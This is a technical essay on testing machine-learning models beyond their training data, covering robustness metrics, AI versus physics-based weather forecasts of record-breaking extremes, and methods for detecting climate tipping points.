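One way to test a model on breakdowns is to train it on milder cases and hold out the more severe ones. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this test for surrogates of industrial simulations, splitting each dataset along its most influential input at three levels of difficulty. In one task, predicting how a hot metal slab deforms between rollers, error rose steadily with distance from the training data. Using several cut-offs therefore shows a trend that a single cut-off would miss. But the trend can't reveal a threshold beyond the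 most severe case in the data. A model of the town trained on demands up to 180 would predict every failure from 181 to 195 correctly and still miss the blackout at 205. The evaluator should also choose the severe cases by their inputs, because choosing them by outcome distorts the comparison.

Ecologists have argued for years about whether to test models by holding out cases by place. Some object that random splits make a model look too accurate because neighbouring sites are so alike, while others object that splitting a map into blocks makes the test harder than real use. Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, ran simulations in which they knew the true values everywhere, and found that each objection was right in some circumstances. Random splits were accurate when the training sites were scattered randomly,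 but too optimistic when the sites were clustered. Block splits were usually too pessimistic. A third method, which matches the distances between test and training sites to the distances the model will face in use, worked in every case except prediction for an entirely new region, where all the splits underestimated the error. Linnenbrink and colleagues recommend restricting predictions to conditions similar to those in the training data. That is little help to an operator during a breakdown, when conditions may be unlike any in the training data.

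Random splits have the same flaw with city data. *CITYREP* (2026) found that these splits made models look better on most urban prediction tasks, especially those with densely sampled data such as population.

Testing a model on a whole new system better matches what a buyer needs to know, but the developers may already have trained the model on that system. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) measured how much such training raises scores, using images of blood cells from different scanners. Training on images from one scanner raised a model's score on that scanner by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, but by only 0.15 on a scanner left out of training. Anyone testing a pretrained model on a public grid dataset should ask whether the dataset was in its training data.

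Testing a model on data from after its training period can exaggerate a problem because the early rounds have less past data to train on. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) separates the effect of time from the effect of training set size by also running random splits with training sets of the same sizes. The remaining difference is due to time. Random splits were adequate where the data had no time structure.

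Simulation is the only way to test a model against events that have never happened, and the value of the test depends on the simulator. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise or simulated fog, was a poor predictor of robustness to photographs that other people had collected in other ways. A good grid simulator calculates the consequences of an outage from physical laws, so its results deserve more trust than those from blurred photographs. But a simulator that leaves out maintenance cannot show that a model fails to account for it.

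### Measures of robustness

Let E(f) be the average error of a model f, with a subscript for the conditions: p for the process that produced the training data and q for the conditions of use. For forecasts stated as probabilities, the error should be a *proper score*, on which a forecaster does best by stating its true probabilities. The simplest measure of robustness is then

error ratio = E_q(f) / E_p(f)

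In the tests by Setinek and colleagues, the best surrogate for the rolling task had an error of 0.020 in familiar conditions and 0.199 in new ones, a ratio of about 10. For the stresses in an electric motor's rotor, the best surrogate's errors were 0.044 and 0.043, a ratio of about 1. These models' training data included the inputs from the new conditions but not the outcomes.

A lower ratio doesn't always identify the better model. Another surrogate for the rolling task had errors of 0.029 and 0.237. Its ratio of about 8 is lower than the previous surrogate's 10, but it was less accurate in both conditions. An evaluator should report both errors along with the ratio.

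New conditions may also be harder for any model, including one trained on them. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) give the example of a model that counts heads of wheat in photographs. Farmers in some regions plant wheat more densely, which makes the heads harder to tell apart. To separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, they tested two models on the same photographs from new places. The model trained partly on data from those places reached 63.3% accuracy, and the other reached 49.6%. The second model's error rate was therefore about 1.4 times the first's (50.4% against 36.7%), a difference that unfamiliarity can explain. The same comparison would help to interpret the results on the altered 14-node grid, where even models trained on all the layouts did badly.

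An average can hide a group of cases in which a model fails. The alternative is

worst-group error = the largest E_g(f) among the groups g

where the groups might be storms, heatwaves and ordinary days. A model that Koh and colleagues trained to detect abusive comments was right 92.2% of the time on average, but only 56.0% of the time for the worst group of comments, sorted by the people they mentioned. Small groups make this measure unreliable. Suppose a model errs in 10% of cases in every one of 20 groups, and each group has ten test cases. The chance that at least one group shows an error rate of 30% or more is 77%. For product reviews from many different users, Koh and colleagues reported the tenth percentile instead of the minimum.

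Taori and colleagues wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy, because a better model usually does better everywhere. They plotted accuracy under shift against ordinary accuracy for many standard models and fitted a curve β. They then defined

effective robustness of f = (accuracy of f under shift) − β(ordinary accuracy of f)

Suppose one model scores 80% on the ordinary test and 75% under shift, while another scores 90% and 76%. If the curve predicts shifted scores of 68% and 79%, their effective robustness is +7 and −3 points. The first model is more robust by this measure, but the second is still slightly more accurate under shift.

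For that reason, Taori and colleagues also report *relative robustness*, the change in shifted accuracy when developers add a robustness technique to a model. Training image classifiers to resist tiny deliberate changes gave them an average of 6.7 points of effective robustness to small differences between video frames. But for one standard design, the technique lowered accuracy on those frames by an average of 8.5 points, so an operator would have been better off without it.

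Effective robustness also requires many comparable models whose accuracy on the ordinary test varies widely. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models* found the measure uninformative when every model scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on that test, because the scores were too close together to fit a meaningful curve. Few operators will have enough models of their grid to use this measure.

Physical laws provide a measure that needs no record of what happened:

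violation rate = share of answers that break a physical constraint by more than a set tolerance

In the town, the loads on the lines must add up to the demand served, and no connected line may carry more than 100 units. At a demand of 205, the straight-line model predicts a load above that limit. The tree predicts loads below it but leaves at least 10 units of demand unaccounted for. Together, the two checks show that both models are wrong, even though the records contain no blackout. But a model that passes both checks can still be wrong. For example, a model could wrongly predict a total blackout at a demand of 190, and it would pass because it has no demand served and no load on any line.

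The choice of quantity to measure also matters. In a sheet-metal bending task, Setinek and colleagues adapted the best surrogate to new conditions, which reduced its average error across all outputs from 0.072 to 0.055. But its error in the stress along the centre of the sheet, the quantity engineers use in practice, rose from 0.032 to 0.132.

### What public benchmarks contribute

WILDS collected ten datasets with real distribution shifts, including tissue samples from different hospitals and satellite images from different years. It made such tests common, and researchers still use it. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), for example, reports results on two of its datasets. In the original experiments, a tumour detector's accuracy fell from 93.2% on new samples from the training hospitals to 70.3% at another hospital. But Koh and colleagues left out real shifts that made little difference, so the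 drops in WILDS don't show how much an average shift lowers performance. None of the ten datasets covers failing infrastructure.

Special training methods did little to close the gaps. Koh and colleagues tried three and found a clear benefit only in detecting abusive comments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that careful ordinary training matched the best special methods on seven other datasets.

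Across many of these benchmarks, models with higher ordinary accuracy also do better under shift, but two papers dispute that a buyer can therefore simply choose the most accurate model. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most leading datasets lack the kind of shift that would expose a *spurious correlation*, a shortcut that works in the training data and fails elsewhere. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched inside the test sets and found groups of cases, sometimes more than half of a set, in which the models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. Because their method looks for such groups, the results don't show how often an operator will meet similar cases, but they do show that a model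 with better average accuracy can still do worse on some groups.

The first of these papers recommends building tests from natural interventions such as a pandemic. For electricity forecasting, the French lockdown would serve.

### How much a few breakdowns can prove

Suppose a system gets through 20 independent breakdowns without a failure. If its true failure rate is r, the chance of this is (1 − r)^20. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

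r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

A system that fails in about one breakdown in seven still has a 5% chance of getting through 20 test breakdowns without a failure. One failure in the 20 raises the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, from about 14% to about 22%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 breakdowns without a failure.

A single outage can involve thousands of decisions, but they are not independent. In the pipeline experiment, 15 flow conditions and three leak states produced 45 recordings per sensor, which were split into 2,340 overlapping windows of ten readings each. Suleiman and colleagues call such windows pseudoreplicates. They also warn that the small spread in their results, 0.6 points around 59.1%, reflects only the randomness of training, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the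 physical experiment.

The formula for correlated forecasters works for correlated decisions too. If there are k outages with m decisions in each, and the decisions within an outage have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent decisions is

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Five outages with 1,000 decisions each and a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 5,000 / 200.8, or about 25, independent decisions. If none of the 5,000 decisions was wrong, treating them all as independent would put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.06%. With 25 effective decisions, the limit is roughly 11%. For estimating how often an outage will include any serious failure, the sample is only five outages, and the limit is 45%.

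Recording more decisions from the same five outages would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 5 / 0.2, which is 25. Ten outages with 100 decisions each would give an effective number of about 48. The correlation is hard to estimate from so few outages, so an evaluator should repeat the calculation with several plausible values. These limits also assume that future outages will resemble the recorded ones, which may not be true after operators change the grid.

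## Testing weather forecasts on record-breaking extremes

Weather forecasting has the best-developed tests of extrapolation, because weather breaks records every year and researchers know which past weather a model learned from. The training data usually comes from ERA5, a global reconstruction that combines old observations with a physics-based model. An AI weather model learns to predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead from its current state, and repeats this step to forecast days ahead. Physics-based models calculate the same step from equations of motion. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading physics-based model in two forms, a single high-resolution forecast called HRES and an ensemble of 50 runs that start from slightly different conditions and together give probabilities.

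### Removing the strongest cyclones from the training data

The most direct test is to remove the most extreme events from the training data and see whether the model can still forecast them. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an early AI weather model. They prepared five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. They measured a tropical cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms.

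| Training set | What it leaves out | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly accurate, somewhat too weak |
| Random | A quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same as with the full set |
| No strong cyclones | All times with tropical pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa), roughly Category 3 to 5 | Stall near 980 hPa, or weaken |
| No strong Western Pacific cyclones | The same, in that basin only | Many fall well below 970 hPa, even in that basin |
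| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | The same, in that basin only | Many fall well below 970 hPa, even in that basin |

Sun and colleagues trained five copies of the model on each set. They tested all 25 copies on the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa in ERA5. They treated these storms as Category 5, the strongest class. For each storm, they started forecasts a day before its pressure passed 988 hPa and again a day after, with 51 slightly different starting conditions each time.

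From the earlier start, the models trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would strengthen for about a day. The strengthening then slowed sharply, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa, at least 10 hPa higher than in the real storms. From the later start, when the storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data, they predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, these models predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, while almost all forecasts from models trained on the full and random sets reached Category 5, about a day late. A few forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

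Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem. The models trained on the full, random and no-strong-cyclone sets were similarly accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones, and the models trained without strong cyclones predicted storm tracks about as well as those trained on the full set. The comparison with the random set also rules out the smaller amount of training data as the cause.

The models' training data included pressures below 970 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two kinds of storm. Tropical cyclones from another ocean basin did help. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones did about as well as the full models.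 A model can apparently reuse what it has learned about the same kind of storm elsewhere, even though its inputs show where a storm is.

Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share the weakness because they learn in much the same way. They did not test this because each test requires retraining a model from scratch, and training one copy of FourCastNet took a week on four high-end processors.

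### Errors on 249,000 local records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) avoided retraining by using real records set after the training period. They counted a temperature or wind speed as a record if it was more extreme than any ERA5 value for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. Over land in 2020, this gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. The number of independent events is much smaller, because one heatwave can break records at hundreds of neighbouring grid points.

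The study compared HRES with three AI models: GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and FuXi from a team in Shanghai. Over all days, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES. But HRES was better for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is made). Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

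The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather beat the old record. Most of the growth came from bias: the forecasts were too cool for heat records, too warm for cold records and too weak for wind records. The charts of two-day forecasts that Zhang and colleagues presented in May 2026 cover margins of up to 6°C for temperature and 6 metres per second for wind. HRES had a nearly constant error for cold records and only slightly underestimated heat and wind records.

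Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data. With a strict cap, error would rise in a straight line, since each extra degree above the cap would add a degree of error. They also found that the AI models tended to miss the same records, so using several of them would offer limited protection. In *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026), team member Erich Fischer called the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. In the same article, Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher outside the team, pointed out that the three models belong to an older generation.

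### Why even a perfect average looks too low on record days

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single forecast. GraphCast's training penalizes squared error, so the model learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If half of the possible futures reach 36°C and half reach 42°C, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C, which none of them reaches. The training of Pangu-Weather and FuXi penalizes absolute error instead, which leads a model towards the median, the value with half of the possible outcomes on either side. Both the average and the median flatten extremes, and they do so more in longer-range forecasts, where the possible outcomes are more spread out. For example, *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) reports that FuXi's ten-day forecasts for 2020 contained 19 cold records where ERA5 has 1,084, and 38 wind records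 where ERA5 has 2,676, in the same sample.

Suppose that the temperature on a certain kind of day follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and that the old record is 40°C. The average and the median are then both 38°C, so a perfect model trained on either kind of error forecasts 38°C every time. Over all such days that forecast has no bias. An evaluator who keeps only the days above some limit u will nevertheless find an average shortfall of

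σ · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (u − μ)/σ

Here μ is the mean, σ the standard deviation, φ the normal density and Φ the cumulative normal distribution.

| Days kept | Average temperature | Forecast | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40°C | 41.1°C | 38°C | 3.1°C |
| Above 41°C | 41.9°C | 38°C | 3.9°C |
| Above 42°C | 42.7°C | 38°C | 4.7°C |
| Above 43°C | 43.6°C | 38°C | 5.6°C |
| Above 44°C | 44.6°C | 38°C | 6.6°C |

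The shortfall rises by nearly a degree for each degree of margin, with no cap anywhere. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove more generally that, for a given state of knowledge, a perfect average forecast is always biased low on days above a limit, and raising the limit never reduces that bias. Real evaluations mix many places and situations, so their curves may be less regular. Still, a shortfall that grows with the margin does not alone show that a model cannot extrapolate.

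Scoring forecasts only on extreme days also rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who predicted 41°C every day would have almost no bias on days above 40°C but would be 3°C too high on average across all days. Statisticians call this the *forecaster's dilemma*.

Anyone managing a threshold needs to know the chance of crossing it, which an average doesn't give. If the town with three power lines expects an average demand of 190 units with a standard deviation of 10, there is still a 16% chance that demand will pass 200.

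Selection by outcome explains why the AI models' bias could grow with the margin, but it cannot by itself explain why HRES did better. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* that the comparison favours HRES because a single simulation, unlike an average, can reach extreme values. But if HRES gave a random draw from the distribution in the example, its draws would still average 38°C on days when the real temperature passed 40°C. HRES would show the same 3.1°C shortfall, and its typical (root-mean-square) error would be 3.8°C, compared with 3.2°C for a forecast of the average.

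Wessel and colleagues' own results suggest that HRES was not such a random draw. On record days, its forecast was above the average of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80% of cases, while a random draw would be above that average about half the time. HRES must have had better information about those days, tended to forecast higher temperatures in general, or been compared against a more favourable standard.

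### The dataset that counts as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature at every point on a global grid, so evaluators compare forecasts with a reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues compared the main AI models with ERA5, the dataset those models were trained on, and compared HRES with the analysis that provides its starting conditions. This is common practice because it avoids penalizing a model for differences between the two datasets, but those differences are large for extremes. ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's model with grid cells about 31 km wide, while the HRES analysis comes from a newer version with cells about 9 km wide and captures more detail in mountains. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records over land in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

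Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. They picked the records from ERA5 and changed only the dataset used to measure the forecasts' errors. The figures are root-mean-square errors for forecasts made two days ahead.

| Records | HRES, against ERA5 | GraphCast, against ERA5 | HRES, against HRES analysis | GraphCast, against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
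| Heat (°C) | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold (°C) | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Wind (m/s) | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For heat and cold records, which forecast does better depends on the reference data used to score them, and Pangu-Weather and FuXi show the same reversal. HRES was better on wind records with either reference.

Zhang and colleagues had checked for both problems. When they measured versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather set up for daily operation against the HRES analysis, HRES was still more accurate, but that analysis is also its own starting point. To avoid selecting by outcome, they also looked only at cases where both GraphCast and HRES had predicted a record, and HRES was again more accurate. Van Velthoven and colleagues ran a similar check against each reference. For heat, GraphCast's error was smaller than HRES's against ERA5 (1.07°C versus 1.31°C) but larger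 against the HRES analysis (1.09°C versus 0.90°C), so the choice of reference matters for temperature even without selection by outcome. The evidence that AI models do worse on temperature records is much weaker than it first appeared, while the evidence on wind has held up better.

Another way to compare single forecasts is to convert each one into a probability forecast by the same statistical method before scoring it. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) did this for HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the AI forecasts often contained more information about extremes than HRES. But the conversion uses the same data as the test, so a forecaster might not achieve the full gain on future records.

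### Scores that count every day

Forecasts that state probabilities can be scored on all days, including those without a record. Let p be the forecast probability of a record, and let o be 1 if the record falls and 0 if it does not. Then

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A lower Brier score is better. If the forecast probability is p and the true chance is q, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest when p equals q, so the Brier score is a proper score.

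In the 38°C example, the true chance of passing 40°C is 16%. A forecaster who states 16% every day gets an average Brier score of 0.13, and one who states 50% gets 0.25. If the evaluator kept only the record days, the 16% forecast would score 0.71 and the 50% forecast would still score 0.25, so the exaggerated forecast would look better.

The Brier score treats a day that beats the record by 0.1°C the same as one that beats it by 5°C. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, takes the size into account by adding up squared errors over every possible temperature z:

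CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{x ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability of a temperature no higher than z, x is the actual temperature, and 1{x ≤ z} is 1 when x ≤ z and 0 otherwise. The *threshold-weighted CRPS* uses the same formula but starts the integral at a threshold u, such as the old record. The score therefore depends only on the probabilities given to temperatures above u, and not on how well a forecast distinguishes 30°C from 35°C if both are below u.

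With u at 40°C, the true distribution in the example scores about 2.7 on a day that reaches 43°C and 0.01 on a day that stays below the record. Shifting the whole forecast up by 4°C lowers the first score to about 0.6 but raises the second to 1.2. The average score over all days is 0.15 for the true distribution and 1.1 for the shifted forecast.

Researchers usually report these scores as a percentage improvement over a baseline:

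skill = 100 × (1 − score of the AI ensemble / score of the physics-based ensemble)

Even a proper score does not show which forecast suits a particular user. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of HRES and AIFS, an AI model from ECMWF. HRES correctly forecast more extremes, which made it more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the loss. AIFS gave fewer false alarms and was more valuable where protection is expensive.

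### AI ensembles on heat and cold records

Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with records because they learn from the same historical data. Members of the team were testing this in June 2026, according to *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026). In October, two other groups published results that put AI ahead of physics-based models on heat.

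Wessel and colleagues tested two Google ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on heat over land in 2022. They also tested a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely issue raw model output. They checked the forecasts mainly against the HRES analysis. In the table below, the skill and frequency figures are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last column covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

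| Ensemble | Brier skill on heat records | Observed records per record expected from the forecasts | Records above every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | Baseline | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | About 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 0.97 | 9–17% |

The last column shows how often the real temperature was higher than in every run of the ensemble, so users would have had no warning of how hot it would get. In London on 19 July 2022, for instance, the temperature was higher than in every run of the physics-based ensemble, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier. But this share covers only record-breaking days, so it favours ensembles that predict records too often. The corrected physics-based ensemble matched WeatherNext 2 on this measure while predicting almost 40% too many records. The Brier skill and the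 frequencies in the middle columns are stronger evidence for the AI models. On threshold-weighted CRPS, which also takes into account how hot the records were, WeatherNext 2 scored 22% to 24% better than the raw physics-based ensemble.

The results again depended on which dataset the forecasts were scored against. Both AI models had been trained partly on the HRES analysis. When scored against ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score than either model for records three days ahead, but not three and a half days ahead. An older version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in 2020, ranking clearly first against ERA5 and last against the HRES analysis.

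Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both reconstructions use their readings. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier skill on records was 10% three days ahead and 19% half a day later. The two AI ensembles missed 50% to 52% of station records entirely, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based ensemble. The AI ensembles still lead in this check, but by a smaller margin, and all the ensembles are worse at predicting the temperature at a station than the average over a grid cell.

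Van Velthoven and colleagues also used forecasts for 2022 to compare four AI ensembles with ECMWF's, but checked them mainly against ERA5. They measured how far each new record exceeded the old one in units of the local year-to-year variation. With the threshold set at the old record, the AI ensembles' skill on threshold-weighted CRPS two days ahead was 18% to 34% for heat and 34% to 41% for cold. Ten days ahead, it was 2% to 10% for heat and 9% to 17% for cold. When they moved the threshold two standard deviations past the old heat record, the two-day skill rose to between 55% and 62%.

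This rise is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it appears, because only 28 combinations of place and time passed the higher threshold, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwave. Most of the gain came from cases where no such record fell. The physics-based ensemble predicted these extreme records about eight times too often, and the AI ensembles avoided many of its false alarms. The overprediction may be partly because the thresholds came from ERA5, whose typical temperatures differ from the physics-based ensemble's. On the 28 cases where such a record did fall, three of the four AI ensembles scored worse than the physics-based one. Cold records give better evidence, because all four AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one two days ahead on 203 cases equally far past the old record.

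### Wind and cyclone intensity

The AI ensembles did less well on wind. Two days ahead, three of them beat ECMWF's ensemble at the old wind record by 16% to 19%, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. For records two standard deviations beyond the old one, ten days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and another ensemble, U-Cast, were about 5% worse than ECMWF's. WeatherNext 2 also predicted such winds about five times as often as they occurred. Only ArchesWeatherGen stayed ahead throughout, and its lead mostly disappeared when the forecasts were checked against the HRES analysis. These tests used instantaneous winds averaged over cells about 150 km wide, so they are weak evidence of how well the systems predict the gusts that bring down power lines.

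Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies and found a similar division for tropical cyclones. AI models predict a cyclone's track well, often better than physics-based models, because large-scale winds steer the storm, but they tend to underestimate its intensity, which depends on a small core. For Hurricane Helene in 2024, three AI models matched an American physics-based model on the track but predicted a storm that was too weak, an error the physics-based model did not make. How accurate an intensity forecast appears can also depend on the reference data, because many cyclones are weaker in ERA5 than in the official storm records.

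The review also concludes that physics-based models remain better on record-breaking events in general. However, its formal comparison excluded preprints, so it did not consider the October results. Nearly all the record tests it covers also used models that give a single forecast. For heat, the newer ensemble results are better evidence about current systems. They do not establish how well AI models forecast cyclone intensity, because Wessel and colleagues tested only temperature, and Van Velthoven and colleagues tested temperature and wind over land. A port or grid operator on a hurricane coast therefore has good reason to use a physics-based intensity forecast alongside an AI track forecast.

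### A local record may be familiar elsewhere

In April 2024 a storm flooded Dubai. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours, averaged over an area of 100 by 100 km. The highest value for that area in the AI models' training data was 33 millimetres. GraphCast and AIFS nevertheless predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, while FuXi's forecast stayed below 33.

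The training data did contain storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with as much rain or more. Sun and colleagues call learning from such storms *translocation*, to distinguish it from extrapolation from weaker events. Their experiments with further training of the models supported translocation and gave no sign of extrapolation. The researchers could not completely rule out other explanations, because that would have required retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms.

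All the tests on heat, cold and wind records define a record locally. A temperature of 40°C was unprecedented in London in 2022, but a global model's training data included many such temperatures from other places. The AI ensembles' success on these records shows that they can forecast conditions new to a location, but not that they could forecast a heatwave stronger than any similar one on Earth. Conversely, familiar values can combine in an unfamiliar way. During the Dubai storm, neither the wind nor the humidity was a local record on its own, but together they carried more moisture northwards than in any of the training data for the area.

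Only the FourCastNet experiment removed a whole class of events worldwide, and its model failed the test. That model was an early one that produced single forecasts, so we don't know whether a current ensemble would give some probability to a storm stronger than any in its training data. Wessel and colleagues suggest retraining models without certain extremes, and testing models on extreme weather from climate simulations that has never occurred. Either test would distinguish extrapolation from translocation. Until someone runs such tests on current ensembles, forecast users can check whether comparable events appear anywhere in the training data. An AI model of a single power grid often can't learn from comparable events elsewhere, as a weather model can.

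## Testing whether a model can foresee a tipping point

Two AI weather models forecast Dubai's record rainfall, probably because their training data contained similar storms elsewhere. Models can't learn about a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north, in the same way, because no similar system exists elsewhere and no instrument has ever recorded a collapse. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, therefore calls human-caused climate tipping a "zero-shot" prediction problem. Researchers can test a method for predicting market crashes on earlier crashes, but they have no earlier cases of human-caused climate tipping to test on.

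Some researchers have tried to get around this by looking for signs of declining stability in a system's everyday fluctuations. Others have trained a model on the system's behaviour at several safe values of a changing condition, then run it at a value past the threshold to see whether it predicts a collapse.

### Critical slowing down

Let x be a system's distance from its equilibrium. Something pulls the system back at a rate r, so that after one time unit a fraction exp(−r) of any disturbance remains. Meanwhile, random shocks of size s keep pushing it away:

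dx = −r · x · dt + s · dW

Here dW stands for random noise. In a short time dt, the shocks add s² · dt to the variance of x, and the pull removes 2r · variance · dt. The two balance when

variance = s² / (2r)

The correlation between readings one time unit apart is exp(−r), because that is the share of each disturbance that survives until the next reading. With s = 1:

| Recovery rate r | Variance | Correlation between successive readings |
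|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.90 |

A weaker pull makes the fluctuations larger and slower. This matters because the pull weakens near many tipping points, as a standard example in Masuda (2026), in *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, shows:

dx/dt = u + x²

While the condition u is negative, the system has a stable equilibrium at x = −√(−u) and an unstable one at +√(−u), which is the point of no return. The recovery rate at the stable equilibrium is 2√(−u), so it falls from 1 when u is −0.25 to 0.1 when u is −0.0025. At u = 0 the two equilibria merge and disappear, and x grows without limit. Researchers call this slowing of recovery *critical slowing down*, and the value of u where the equilibrium disappears is one kind of *bifurcation*.

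Analysts can look for slowing down without knowing the system's equations. They usually calculate the variance and correlation in a moving window and test whether both rise. They often measure the trend with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every later value is higher than every earlier one and near 0 if the values have no overall direction.

### Tipping without a usable warning

In *noise-induced tipping*, random shocks push the system past the point of no return while its equilibrium is still stable. In the same equation with shocks of size 0.1, x typically strays about 0.07 from equilibrium at u = −0.25, where the point of no return is 1 away. At u = −0.01, x typically strays 0.16 and the point of no return is only 0.2 away, so the system will probably tip before u reaches zero. If u stopped rising at −0.04, a run of shocks would still tip the system eventually, but the recovery rate would stay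 constant and the variance would give no warning.

In *rate-induced tipping*, a condition changes too fast for the system to follow. One of the test systems in Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, obeys, apart from noise,

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − 1

For any fixed λ, the system has a stable equilibrium at −1 − λ and recovers at a rate of 2, so no value of λ is a threshold. But the equilibrium moves as λ rises, and x lags behind it. If λ keeps rising by more than 1 per time unit, x falls too far behind to return to it. Another test system is soil that warms with the air. Microbes in warmer soil release more heat, and if the air warms fast enough, the soil heats up uncontrollably.

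Even where a threshold exists, fast change can delay the warning. Lohmann simulated a system while moving its condition steadily across a threshold. Variance and correlation rose sharply just before the system jumped, long after the condition had crossed the threshold. Lohmann measured this rise across thousands of simulations, but an analyst with a single record must first subtract the underlying trend, and subtracting it removed much of the signal in the simulations.

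Variance can also rise when no threshold is near. Masuda simulated a process with no tipping point whose fluctuations grew as the condition changed. Kendall's τ averaged 0.87 for this process, compared with 0.68 to 0.84 for the simulated systems that were approaching a threshold.

### Classifiers trained on simulated transitions

Records of real tipping points are scarce, so in 2021 Thomas Bury and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated data. According to Sevinchan and colleagues, a program generates random pairs of equations and finds where their equilibria lose stability. The network then learns to tell from a simulated time series which of three kinds of bifurcation is approaching, or whether none is.

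Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a similar network to recognize *flickering*, in which noise drives a system back and forth between two stable states. They trained it on 4,000 simulated series, half of them with flickering, and tested it on six systems with different equations. In the test cases without flickering, they raised the noise and then lowered it, so that variance rose even though the system was not about to tip. In most of the systems, variance alone distinguished the two kinds of case little better than guessing. The network did much better than variance in all six.

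TipPFN, a model that Sevinchan and colleagues introduced in May 2026, estimates how far a system is from its threshold, on a scale from 1 (far away) to 0 (at the threshold). It learned from about a million exercises built from some 120,000 simulated systems, with the same three kinds of bifurcation that Bury's team used. A user can give it a new record alone or with complete earlier records from the same system as examples, without retraining the model.

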